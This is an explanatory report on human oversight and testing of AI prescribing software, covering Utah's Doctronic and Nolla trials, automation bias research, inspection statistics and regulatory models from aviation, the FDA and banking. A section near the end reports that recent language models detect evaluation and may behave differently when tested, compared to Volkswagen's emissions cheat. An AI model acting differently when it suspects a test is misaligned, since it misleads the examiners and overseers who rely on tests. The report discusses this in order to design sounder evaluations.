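An inspector can settle the first four by reading the procedure and the logs. The fifth needs measurement, because someone has to decide how many outputs are too many. The draft would also stop hospitals from making employment or payment conditional on using a tool, which should make it easier for a clinician to refuse one.

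Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems. Most of its requirements apply to the company that builds the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14's stated aim is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). It does not generally require a person to judge every output. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before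 anyone acts on it.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and sorts their systems into four levels by impact. At the two lower levels, software may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, people must intervene at specified points and make the final decision.

Suppose a clinician signs 60 software-drafted renewals an hour. If this were a high-impact federal decision in Canada, the signature would formally meet the requirement for a human final decision. Compliance with Article 14 would be arguable, because the clinician can reject any draft and the developer may well have built a suitable screen. Utah's fifth exclusion directly addresses the clinician's workload, so it is the best of the three rules for an inspector who can prove the overload.

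### Whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

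Training people about AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult a set with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and the doctors had 75 minutes, an average of 12.5 per case, which is far more than a reviewer working through a renewal queue has.

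*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up study, tested a remedy. Seventy-two doctors trained to use AI worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The result is encouraging, but the traffic light is also software, and it will show green for any mistake those three models share with the chatbot.

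These trials measured the quality of the final answer. An inspector also wants to know the catch rate, the share of the software's errors that the reviewer notices. *EduPanel* (2026) measured this in education, where experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI had reported something that was not there, but 40% of those where it had overlooked something. For a prescription reviewer, overlooked problems are the greater worry, because a missing warning leaves nothing on the screen to question.

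The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people rely more on software as its output gets harder to check. It also reports that explanations do not consistently help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. A regulator who requires only an explanation with each output could therefore make human review worse.

Asking people to record their own judgment before they see the software's advice may do more to reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made their own identification before seeing advice. Researchers counted a switch to an incorrect recommendation as automation bias, and the rates in the two samples were 9.0% and 3.9%. The task was too different from reading mammograms for a direct comparison.

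All the medical experiments put errors in 30% to 50% of the cases that counted, far more than a working system should produce. People searching for something rare tend to miss it more often, so reviewers of good software may catch a smaller share of its errors than these doctors did. On the other hand, no patient was at risk in the written cases, so some participants may have tried less hard than they would at work.

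### Green's objection to human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, surveyed 41 such policies and drew on the earlier evidence to argue that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). The policies also do harm by legitimising faulty software. An agency facing criticism of a program can answer that an official makes the final decision, and the vendor can answer that its product only gives advice. The official can't reliably correct the program, so its faults remain, and everyone has a reason not to fix them.

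Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Human review can work in some settings. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial of AMIE, Google's experimental medical model, in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented findings) in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists working with the model identified most of its hallucinations, and the combination produced fewer errors overall. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex, and the 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it omits any they missed.

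In court, when a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the judge may rule for the other side by default, but someone should first check that the paperwork supports the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a program that cites the relevant passages for each requirement in debt cases. Its users' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, their reviewing time fell by more than a quarter, and they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed. The program made checking easier by taking people to the evidence, which fits the finding that reliance grows when checking is hard.

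These results show that Green's first premise is too sweeping if it means that people can never oversee software. They don't justify a rule that merely requires a person to be present. The best response is to accept most of Green's argument and make permission to use the software depend on the measured share of its errors that reviewers catch, in the actual workplace and at the actual speed. This is close to Green's own demand for evidence. It also keeps people reviewing individual cases, which approval of a whole system can't replace, because only a person looking at one case will learn that the hospital stopped this patient's drug last week. Reviewers also need the power to act on what they see. Colorado's caseworkers noticed that their benefits software was wrong, and resorted to entering fictitious data.

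### What mock juries reward

Reviewers also think about what will happen to them if they overrule the software and turn out to be wrong. In the Brown University malpractice experiment, 652 adults read about the missed brain bleed and another 682 read about a missed lung cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the case and then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for all five versions of each case.

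| What participants learned | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and is wrong in 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Telling participants about the false alarms removed the penalty for overruling a correct flag in the brain bleed case but helped much less in the cancer case. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, suggested in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people assume AI "gets everything perfect" until they see its error rates.

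The follow-up used the brain-bleed case again, with 282 participants, but changed the workflow instead of the information. In both versions, the radiologist overruled a correct AI flag. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). That is about the same as the earlier result with no AI.

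A separate experiment tested whether an AI's agreement makes a doctor's decision seem more reasonable. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient harmed by a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy, which the doctor had chosen with or against an AI's advice. They asked 1,202 American adults to rate the decision's reasonableness from 1 to 7. The standard dose averaged 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had recommended something else. The non-standard dose averaged 5.16 and 4.74, so the AI's support added 0.42 points in both cases. A sample of 248 German doctors also thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. Their view matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The answers date from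 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

A radiologist who knows these results has a reason to defer to the software. Following a false alarm usually leads to one more scan, which someone else pays for, but overruling a correct alarm may lead to a lost lawsuit. Bernstein told Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, that the likely result is defensive medicine, with doctors ordering follow-up tests to protect themselves. Grayson Baird, a co-author, makes the same point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, adding that patients bear the anxiety and everyone shares the cost. Utah's draft could strengthen this incentive because, as Nonalgorithmic describes it, the presumption in the clinician's favour covers acting on an output that proves wrong but not rejecting one that proves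 right.

Doctors can also protect themselves by leaving a record. Bernstein and the law professor Brian Sheppard stressed careful documentation in an interview with AJMC (2026). A useful record would contain the reviewer's own reading, time-stamped before the software's answer appeared, and the reason for any disagreement with the software. An inspector could use these records to count how often the reviewer abandoned a correct first reading after seeing a wrong output. But reading everything twice uses some of the time the software was meant to save, and a hurried doctor can paste the same sentence of disagreement into every chart.

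Mock juries provide limited evidence about real ones. The participants read a short summary on their own, heard no opposing experts and did not deliberate. The radiology studies also covered only missed findings, so they can't show how a jury would treat a doctor whose reliance on a false alarm led to a harmful operation. But if doctors believe the results, they have the incentive whether or not real juries would decide the same way.

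### Working out whether a review is nominal

A review is nominal when it makes little difference to what reaches the patient. Suppose an inspector visits a clinic where three clinicians each approve renewals drafted by the same software. The figures are invented, but an inspector could obtain real ones of each kind.

The inspector first finds out how long a proper review takes. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) says a renewal may require checking whether the patient's condition has changed, whether laboratory tests are overdue, and whether there are side effects or interactions with new drugs. Unhurried clinicians take three minutes on average to check all of this. Next, independent clinicians decide 1,000 past cases without seeing the software's answers, then conclude that it was wrong in 20, or 2%.

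Finally, the inspector plants 50 faulty renewals in each clinician's queue and blocks them from reaching a pharmacy. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that artificial errors can be too easy to spot and so overstate detection, so the planted errors should copy faults that the software has really made. They should also be rare, perhaps one in every hundred cases. At that rate, a clinician who reviews 12 cases an hour would need more than ten working weeks to see all 50, so the inspector might pool a team's results.

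| | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs per hour | 60 | 12 | 20 |
| Minutes available per case | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Override rate | 0.4% | 2.1% | 10% |
| Planted errors caught | 8 of 50 (16%) | 41 of 50 (82%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Wrong renewals still approved, per 1,000 | 17 | 4 | 14 |

Clinician A's review is nominal, and the inspector could have suspected this before planting any errors. At three minutes a case, A can properly review at most 20 of the 60 cases in the hour. The override rate is also too low. Even if every override corrected a real error, A would catch at most 0.4 ÷ 2, or 20%, of the software's mistakes. A caught 16% of the 50 planted errors. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 29%, but even 29% would be poor.

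An inspector can't tell from a low override rate whether a reviewer is really overseeing the software without also knowing how often the software is wrong. If the software were wrong once in 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would override 0.1% of its outputs.

Clinician C would pass a careless inspection, having just enough time and overriding one output in ten. The override rate combines two things:

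override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + (share of correct outputs × false-alarm rate)

For C, the first part is 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6%. The remaining 9.4% is objections to correct renewals, so about 94 of every 100 overrides are mistakes. Habitual distrust can produce this pattern, because distrustful reviewers will override often whether or not they have looked carefully. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression.

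These results alone don't determine the pass mark. It is sensible to compare them with how many faults competent clinicians catch when they see the same 50 faulty cases with plenty of time and no recommendation on the screen. If they find 44, B is doing nearly as well as anyone could, and A and C are not. If they find only 10, the faults are too subtle for human review and the software needs fixing. For C, the inspector should also look at the screen and the training before blaming the person.

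The inspector should also ask what the clinic told its reviewers about the software. *Counting the Bandages* describes a test, apparently with language models as the reviewers, in which the error rate was 30%. When the reviewers were told it was 3%, they did not check the source material in 29 of 40 reviews, whereas every reviewer who was told the true rate checked it. A vendor's flattering accuracy figure might also make human reviewers less likely to check.

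To repeat these checks later, an inspector needs records of what information the system used, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. Public Citizen wants medical boards to require these records. It would take little extra work to also record when the clinician opened each case and each test result.

A clinic that fails can slow the queue or give its reviewers better information. It might instead argue that the software is good enough to run without review, which is reasonable if it has the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* suggests a rule of thumb of about 3/*q* independent audits without an error, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review would be acceptable. If that rate is one in 1,000, the clinic needs about 3,000 audits without an error. In Utah, a clinic that dropped review would also lose the legal benefits of having a reviewer, because the draft would class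 the system as autonomous.

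## Testing software before it may decide, and again when it changes

A clinic that wants to stop reviewing its software's renewals has to show that the software can work alone. A company with a new product has to show the same thing before it has any record. A doctor would pass an examination and then work under supervision. An examination alone isn't enough for software either, because real patients will present it with situations that no examiner thought of. Utah therefore uses staged authorisation, in which the software does the real job from the first day while doctors check all of its work, and the state allows lighter checking as good results accumulate.

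### Getting into a Utah trial

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* has eight steps. A company starts with a conversation and a proposal of two to ten pages. If the idea passes this stage, the company writes a longer proposal, usually of 20 to 50 pages, covering what the product will do, how it was built and how the company will manage the risks. The office's staff review this proposal first, then outsiders with clinical, technical and public-health experience. The company then provides a demonstration or a working copy so that staff can try to make the product fail. If the product generates text, the company also hands over the test cases from its own attempts to make it fail.

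Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't approve a trial alone. Under the rules in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. A working group of the state medical board, formed after the board objected to the first trial, comments on proposals. Companies may suggest their own pass marks, but the office and the licensing agency must approve them. New proposals will also go to third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test or audit software for a regulator or for the firm being regulated.

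An applicant doesn't have to satisfy every item on the scoring sheet, and the office generally accepts a concrete commitment to build a safeguard later. That is reasonable when the safeguard matters only in a later stage, but nobody can test it until it is built.

### The stages

Doctronic's original agreement required doctors to review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached a pharmacy. The state has since tightened the rule to require this review for 250 prescriptions in each group of medications. Under the old rule, if one request in 25 had been for a blood thinner, the software could have passed this stage after doctors had reviewed about ten blood-thinner renewals.

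Nolla Health's trial goes further than renewals because its software diagnoses mild acne and starts treatment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reported the state's authorisation in October. Vaidya (2026) counted three new trials that could eventually run without human review in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. Nolla's software may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels. It must block the request or hand the patient to a doctor if it meets a hard stop, such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18.

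| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | A doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy | Two independent doctors review every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Condition for moving on | 250 prescriptions in the medication group, plus the state's approval | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops across "hundreds of cases" |
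| Second stage | Doctors review every decision afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Doctors review decisions afterwards, each week |
| Third stage | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors review at least 10% each month, plus every adverse event and disagreement |

If a severe adverse event or critical failure occurs in Nolla's trial, the company must report it to the state within 24 hours, and the software returns to full review.

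Doctronic's signed agreement, as published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, lists three first-stage benchmarks but gives no pass mark for any of them, a weakness that Nolla's conditions avoid. Only one benchmark, how often the software and the doctors agree, concerns clinical judgment. The other two are the share of requests the software approves and the share that reach the pharmacy. The second stage may also be weaker than the agreement suggests, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases.

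### What Doctronic's trial has found

Doctronic's software went live in January 2026, and Utah published five months of results in May. The software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and considered the other 31% too cautious.

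A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and usually agreed with the software. Counting a renewal as a success if either doctor agreed raised the software's score on renewals from 91% to 97%. This method can only raise the score, because the second doctor did not review renewals that the first had approved. When referrals are counted too, the first doctors agreed with about 85% of the software's decisions (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). The same software would therefore pass or fail a 95% test depending on how the examiner counted.

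The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement on a published scale, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". An outside team found that the software might be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

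Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and the office had said that any continuation would need a new decision. The trial evidently went on, because Tanner reported that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November. The software was still under first-stage review after ten months of live use.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. A program that averages one serious error per 250 cases would still get this result about 37% of the time, so the review doesn't rule out that error rate.

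Statisticians usually look for the highest error rate that would produce a run of cases with no errors at least 5% of the time. If the error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* error-free cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 with *n* = 250 gives an error rate of about 1.2%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives nearly the same answer, and the rule of thumb for clinics that want to drop review comes from this shortcut.

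| Clean cases in a row | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Reviewing time at three minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12.5 hours |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 62.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,500 hours |

At an error rate of 1.2%, software that handled 100,000 renewals would make 1,200 serious errors. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases with no serious errors, or about 47,000 if one occurs. Finding enough patients could take much longer than the doctors' work, which is about 1,500 hours, or roughly nine months full-time for one person.

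These figures are optimistic, partly because they assume that the reviewer notices every serious error and that the cases are independent. If doctors catch only half of the serious errors, 250 cases in a row with none detected are still consistent with a serious error rate as high as about 2.4%. The cases may not be independent either, since Matt Pavelle of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that many patients quickly return to renew a second or third prescription. If the software misses one patient's kidney disease, that patient's three renewals all test the same mistake.

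In defence of Utah's design, the first 250 cases don't have to show on their own that the software is safe, because doctors go on checking every decision in the second stage. An error in that stage can reach a patient, but the doctors should find it soon afterwards. The limits on drugs and patients also reduce the harm a typical error can do. However, by the time review falls to a sample, even a spotless record over 1,250 cases would still be compatible with one serious error in about 420. That rate might be tolerable for acne cream, but it is too high for blood thinners.

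Nolla's requirement that the software miss no hard stops has the same problem on a smaller scale. If 4% of applicants should trigger a hard stop, 250 cases will contain about ten of them, and a program that catches all ten could still miss as many as 26% of such applicants in general use. An examiner can easily fix this by testing the stops separately on 300 invented applicants who are pregnant, too young or already taking a conflicting drug, and no real person is at risk if the software fails.

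### What a 95% pass mark lets through

Utah doesn't give an exact number of cases for Nolla's 95% test. If the test had 250 cases, like Doctronic's, the software could disagree with the doctors 12 times and still pass, but a 13th disagreement would lower its score to 94.8% and it would fail. The binomial distribution shows that luck matters a good deal in a test of this size.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing with 250 cases | Chance of passing with 1,000 cases |
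|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 52% | 54% |
| 97% | 96% | over 99.9% |

With 250 cases, one in ten programs with a true agreement rate of 93% would pass, and nearly half of those exactly at the required 95% would fail. With 1,000 cases, almost none of the 93% programs would pass, but nearly half of those exactly at 95% would still fail. A regulator that wants good confidence of at least 95% agreement should therefore set the pass mark somewhat above 95%, and the developer should aim higher still.

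Repeated attempts make the test easier to pass. A program with a true rate of 93% that took the 250-case test five times, with new patients each time, would have about a 42% chance of passing at least once. Human candidates also retake examinations, but they usually study in between. The regulator should decide in advance how many attempts to allow and what the company must fix before each new one, and it should count all the attempts when it judges the result.

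A pass mark of 95% also does little to catch shared error. The program in the earlier example, which was wrong only about one drug interaction, in 2% of renewals, would produce an average of five disagreements in 250 cases and would pass more than 99% of the time. A pass mark based on averages also needs a rule about severity, such as Nolla's ban on missed hard stops, and that rule helps only if the dangerous interaction is on the list of hard stops.

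### Why agreement is not correctness

The doctors in Doctronic's trial judged whether renewal was appropriate based on the information the software had gathered. If the patient forgot to mention a new heart condition and the software's questions didn't cover it, the doctor might approve the renewal too. Their shared mistake would then count as a success in the agreement rate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has considered requiring access to the patient's health record, and State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists improved record requirements among the changes to the trial. Reviewers would test the software better if they could see the record, even if the software had no access to it.

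Careless reviewers also produce high agreement rates. In the earlier inspection example, the same software would score 99.6% with the hurried Clinician A, 97.9% with the careful B and 90% with the distrustful C. An agreement rate therefore needs to come with evidence that the reviewers can catch mistakes.

Doctors also often disagree with one another. If two competent doctors reach the same decision in only 91% of cases, an excellent third doctor might fail a test that requires 95% agreement. In its rules, Utah sensibly asks companies to publish how often their software disagrees with doctors beside a measured rate of disagreement among doctors. The State of Utah slides indicate that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the software about as often as with each other. That is a good result, though it could mean the software repeats the doctors' common mistakes.

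Because Nolla has two reviewers, a regulator has to decide before it sees the data whether agreement means that both doctors agree with the software or that at least one does. If each doctor independently agrees with the software in 97% of cases, both will agree in about 94%, which fails the test, while at least one will agree in 99.9%.

A disagreement can also mean that the software was right. In the study that Doctronic attached to its application, experts reviewed the cases where the software and the clinician had reached different diagnoses, and preferred the software's in 36.1% of them. This figure comes from the company's own study and needs outside confirmation. A regulator could handle disagreements in a similar way, by having an expert decide who was right without knowing which answer came from the software. The same expert should also review a sample of cases where the software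 and the clinician agreed, to find mistakes they both made.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected in a letter to the medical board that agreement rates alone don't show that the software is safe for independent use. It also pointed out that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that reviewers analyse each disagreement for risk and that the software must show consistent safety before it advances. The ACP's argument is stronger on missed illness, because a disagreement can reveal a case only if the doctor had enough information to disagree. Finding the rest requires tracking patients' later laboratory results, emergency visits and changes of treatment. The office had deferred most measures of benefit to later stages, but the first stage should include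 outcomes that reveal harm.

### Evidence about how the software was built

Aviation's safety targets are much stricter than any of these trials could verify. Regulators want a failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take some three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one test rig. Regulators therefore also examine how a company wrote and checked its software.

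The main standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels according to what could happen if it failed. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and the developer must meet 71 objectives. Level D, for minor consequences, has 26, and Level E has none because a failure would not affect safety. At the higher levels, the developer must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it, and someone other than the programmer must do many of the checks. For Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if a program releases a drug only when the dose is unchanged and the kidney test is recent, the developer must test that the program withholds the drug when only the kidney test is out of date.

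These methods show that software meets its requirements, but the requirements can be wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight-control function pushed the nose down because of false data from a single sensor, contributing to two crashes that killed 346 people. The software did what its specification required. An assurance level is also unreliable if it is based on a wrong judgment about the consequences of failure. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, assuming pilots would respond quickly.

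Requirements for learned software can't be traced to particular lines of code. A single input can run every line of a neural network, because the code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so testers learn almost nothing about the network's behaviour by checking that every line has run. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has responded with "learning assurance", which moves much of the scrutiny to the data. A developer defines the conditions in which the component will work and shows that the training and test data represent them. The developer must also keep the test data separate from the training data and check that small changes in the input don't cause unreasonable changes in the output. The agency assumes in its guidance that training stops before approval, so that passengers fly with the same version that was examined.

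In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed standards for trustworthy AI. They concentrate on software that assists people or works with them, where a person can still step in. Standards for more autonomous systems are to follow later, even though aviation has decades of experience in software assurance.

A medical regulator could borrow the idea of matching the amount of evidence to the worst plausible consequence, so that software for blood thinners would face more checks than software for acne cream. It would have trouble obtaining evidence about training data when a company has built its product on another firm's language model, since the applicant may not know what data that model was trained on. Utah's approach to new prescriptions partly avoids this problem. The office wants rule-based limits around the learned software, and engineers can check such limits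 much as they would check aircraft code. But the rules rely on what the learned software records, so a rule that blocks a drug during pregnancy won't work if the chatbot records the patient's answer incorrectly.

### When an update needs a new test

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many referrals the doctors found too cautious. The state says it is in no hurry. The referrals judged too cautious were about 9% of all requests, so the change would be substantial, and the software could also approve some requests it had been right to refer. The doctors' results would not apply to the tuned software because it would make different errors.

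Doctronic's agreement counts patients and prescriptions towards each stage, regardless of which version of the software handled them. If the company updated the software after every 50 patients, 250 cases without an error would include only 50 from the newest version, too few to rule out an error rate of about 5.8%. The older cases are still useful evidence if the changes were small, but someone has to show that they were. The law professor Michelle Mello, quoted by TechTarget, warned about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the original level of scrutiny.

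Requiring a complete new trial for every update would also be a mistake, because companies would put off fixing known faults and patients would go on using the worse version. Device makers in the United States normally need a new FDA review if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that changes often, the FDA offers a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, can make them without applying again.

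Such a plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making each one, including the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results that the new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The maker of a program that reads retinal photographs might plan to retrain it for a new camera. The protocol might require testing the new version on 2,000 photographs from that camera, read independently by specialists, and the new version would have to miss no more disease than the old one. If it fails, the maker can't release it. Using the program to look for a different disease would change its intended use, which would fall outside the plan and normally require a new application.

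The weakness of these plans is that the manufacturer usually runs the tests and judges the results, long after the FDA reviewed the protocol. A company that reuses the same test set for every update will also gradually fit its software to that set, even if nobody means to cheat. A regulator could keep some of the test cases itself, or have a third-party evaluator keep them.

For a prescription program, a regulator could match the new test to the change:

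| Change | Reasonable test before release |
|---|---|
| New wording on a payment screen | Automated checks that no clinical decision has changed |
| One more blood-pressure drug | Invented cases for that drug's interactions, then doctors' review of its first renewals |
| A looser threshold for approval | A comparison with the old version on past cases, then full review of the requests it newly approves |
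| A different underlying language model | The whole examination again, and a return to the first stage |

Comparing a new version with the old one takes doctors little time because they only need to review the cases where the two decide differently. If a company runs 10,000 past requests through both and the decisions differ in 120, reviewing those at three minutes each takes six hours. This works well for the part of the program that makes the final decision. It works less well for a chatbot, because the old records only contain answers to the questions the old version asked, and the new one might have asked something else. To test a chatbot, an examiner needs actors or simulated patients who can answer whatever it asks.

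The operator also has to know when an update happens. If a product sends its questions to a language model on another company's computers, that company may replace the model without the hospital doing anything. The contract should fix the model's version and require notice of any replacement early enough to run the tests first.

### Leaked questions, narrow tests and software that suspects a test

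Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include the questions examiners later ask. A model that has seen an answer can repeat it without being able to solve a similar case. Medical boards have long worried about candidates who memorise leaked questions, but a developer can train a model on a whole question bank, sometimes unintentionally. Examiners can guard against this by keeping their cases private and by changing details that ought to change the answer, such as the patient's kidney function. They can also compare scores on old and newly written questions. A program that gets 96% of the old ones right and 84% of equally hard new ones has probably seen some of the answers.

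A secret examination can still test the wrong things. Written cases usually state the relevant facts, while real patients leave them out, mix up their tablets and photograph the wrong bottle. Supervised trials capture more of these mistakes, but people who sign up to renew a prescription through a chatbot may be more comfortable with technology than those who would use it once it became routine. An overall result can also hide problems. Doctronic's service drew early praise for supporting several languages, but an overall agreement rate could hide poor performance in one of them. Examiners should report results separately for the groups most likely to have trouble, and check that each group has enough cases to support a conclusion.

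Less commonly, software may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to turn up their pollution controls during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions while driving the cars.

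Volkswagen's engineers programmed that behaviour deliberately. Recent language models can behave similarly without being programmed to, because they have learned what tests look like. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a recent model often raised the possibility that it was being evaluated. Raising this possibility doesn't necessarily change how a model acts, and it may be reasonable when a written case is tidy. But an examiner can no longer assume that a model that is careful in the test will be as careful in ordinary work.

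Staged authorisation helps here because first-stage cases come from real patients and resemble the ones the software will handle later. The company can keep this advantage by leaving any mention of the trial or the reviewing doctor out of the software's instructions. Before the first stage, it can also run the software silently alongside an existing clinic, recording what the software would have decided while the clinic's doctors make the actual decisions. Examiners can then mix invented cases into the same stream, in the same format, and compare how the software treats the two. If it asks invented patients more questions than real ones with the same complaint, the examination has overestimated how well it performs with real patients.

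## Inspecting software in service

Even an accurate examination goes out of date as settings, components and patients change. To learn how the software performs now, an inspector must find out what software the organisation uses, obtain its records, re-run or sample its decisions, look for drift and for harm to particular groups, and report the results. American bank examiners have done this work longest, and their guidance on credit-scoring models dates from 1997.

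### What bank examiners ask for

Bank examiners are officials who check whether banks operate safely and obey the law. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to flag suspicious payments and to estimate how much they could lose. A large bank may have thousands of models, so examiners look closely at only a few and mostly check the bank's model risk management, which is its own work of listing, validating and monitoring its models.

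For 15 years the standard text was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. The letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), gives two main reasons why models cause losses. A model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for the wrong purpose or misunderstand its limits. The hospital that extended the digoxin program's kidney-test limit to twelve months made the second kind of mistake.

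Banks were to keep an inventory of every model in use, under development or recently retired. Retired models belong on the list because the loans they approved may run for decades. Banks also had to validate each model, including any they bought, and review it at least once a year. Validators examined the design, monitored the model in use and compared its predictions with what happened. Validators were generally supposed to be people who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed.

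The guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the letter defines as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. An examiner can test for it by asking when the validators last objected to a model and what the bank did next. Validators who have never delayed a model may have reviewed only sound ones, but more probably they lack incentives, competence or influence.

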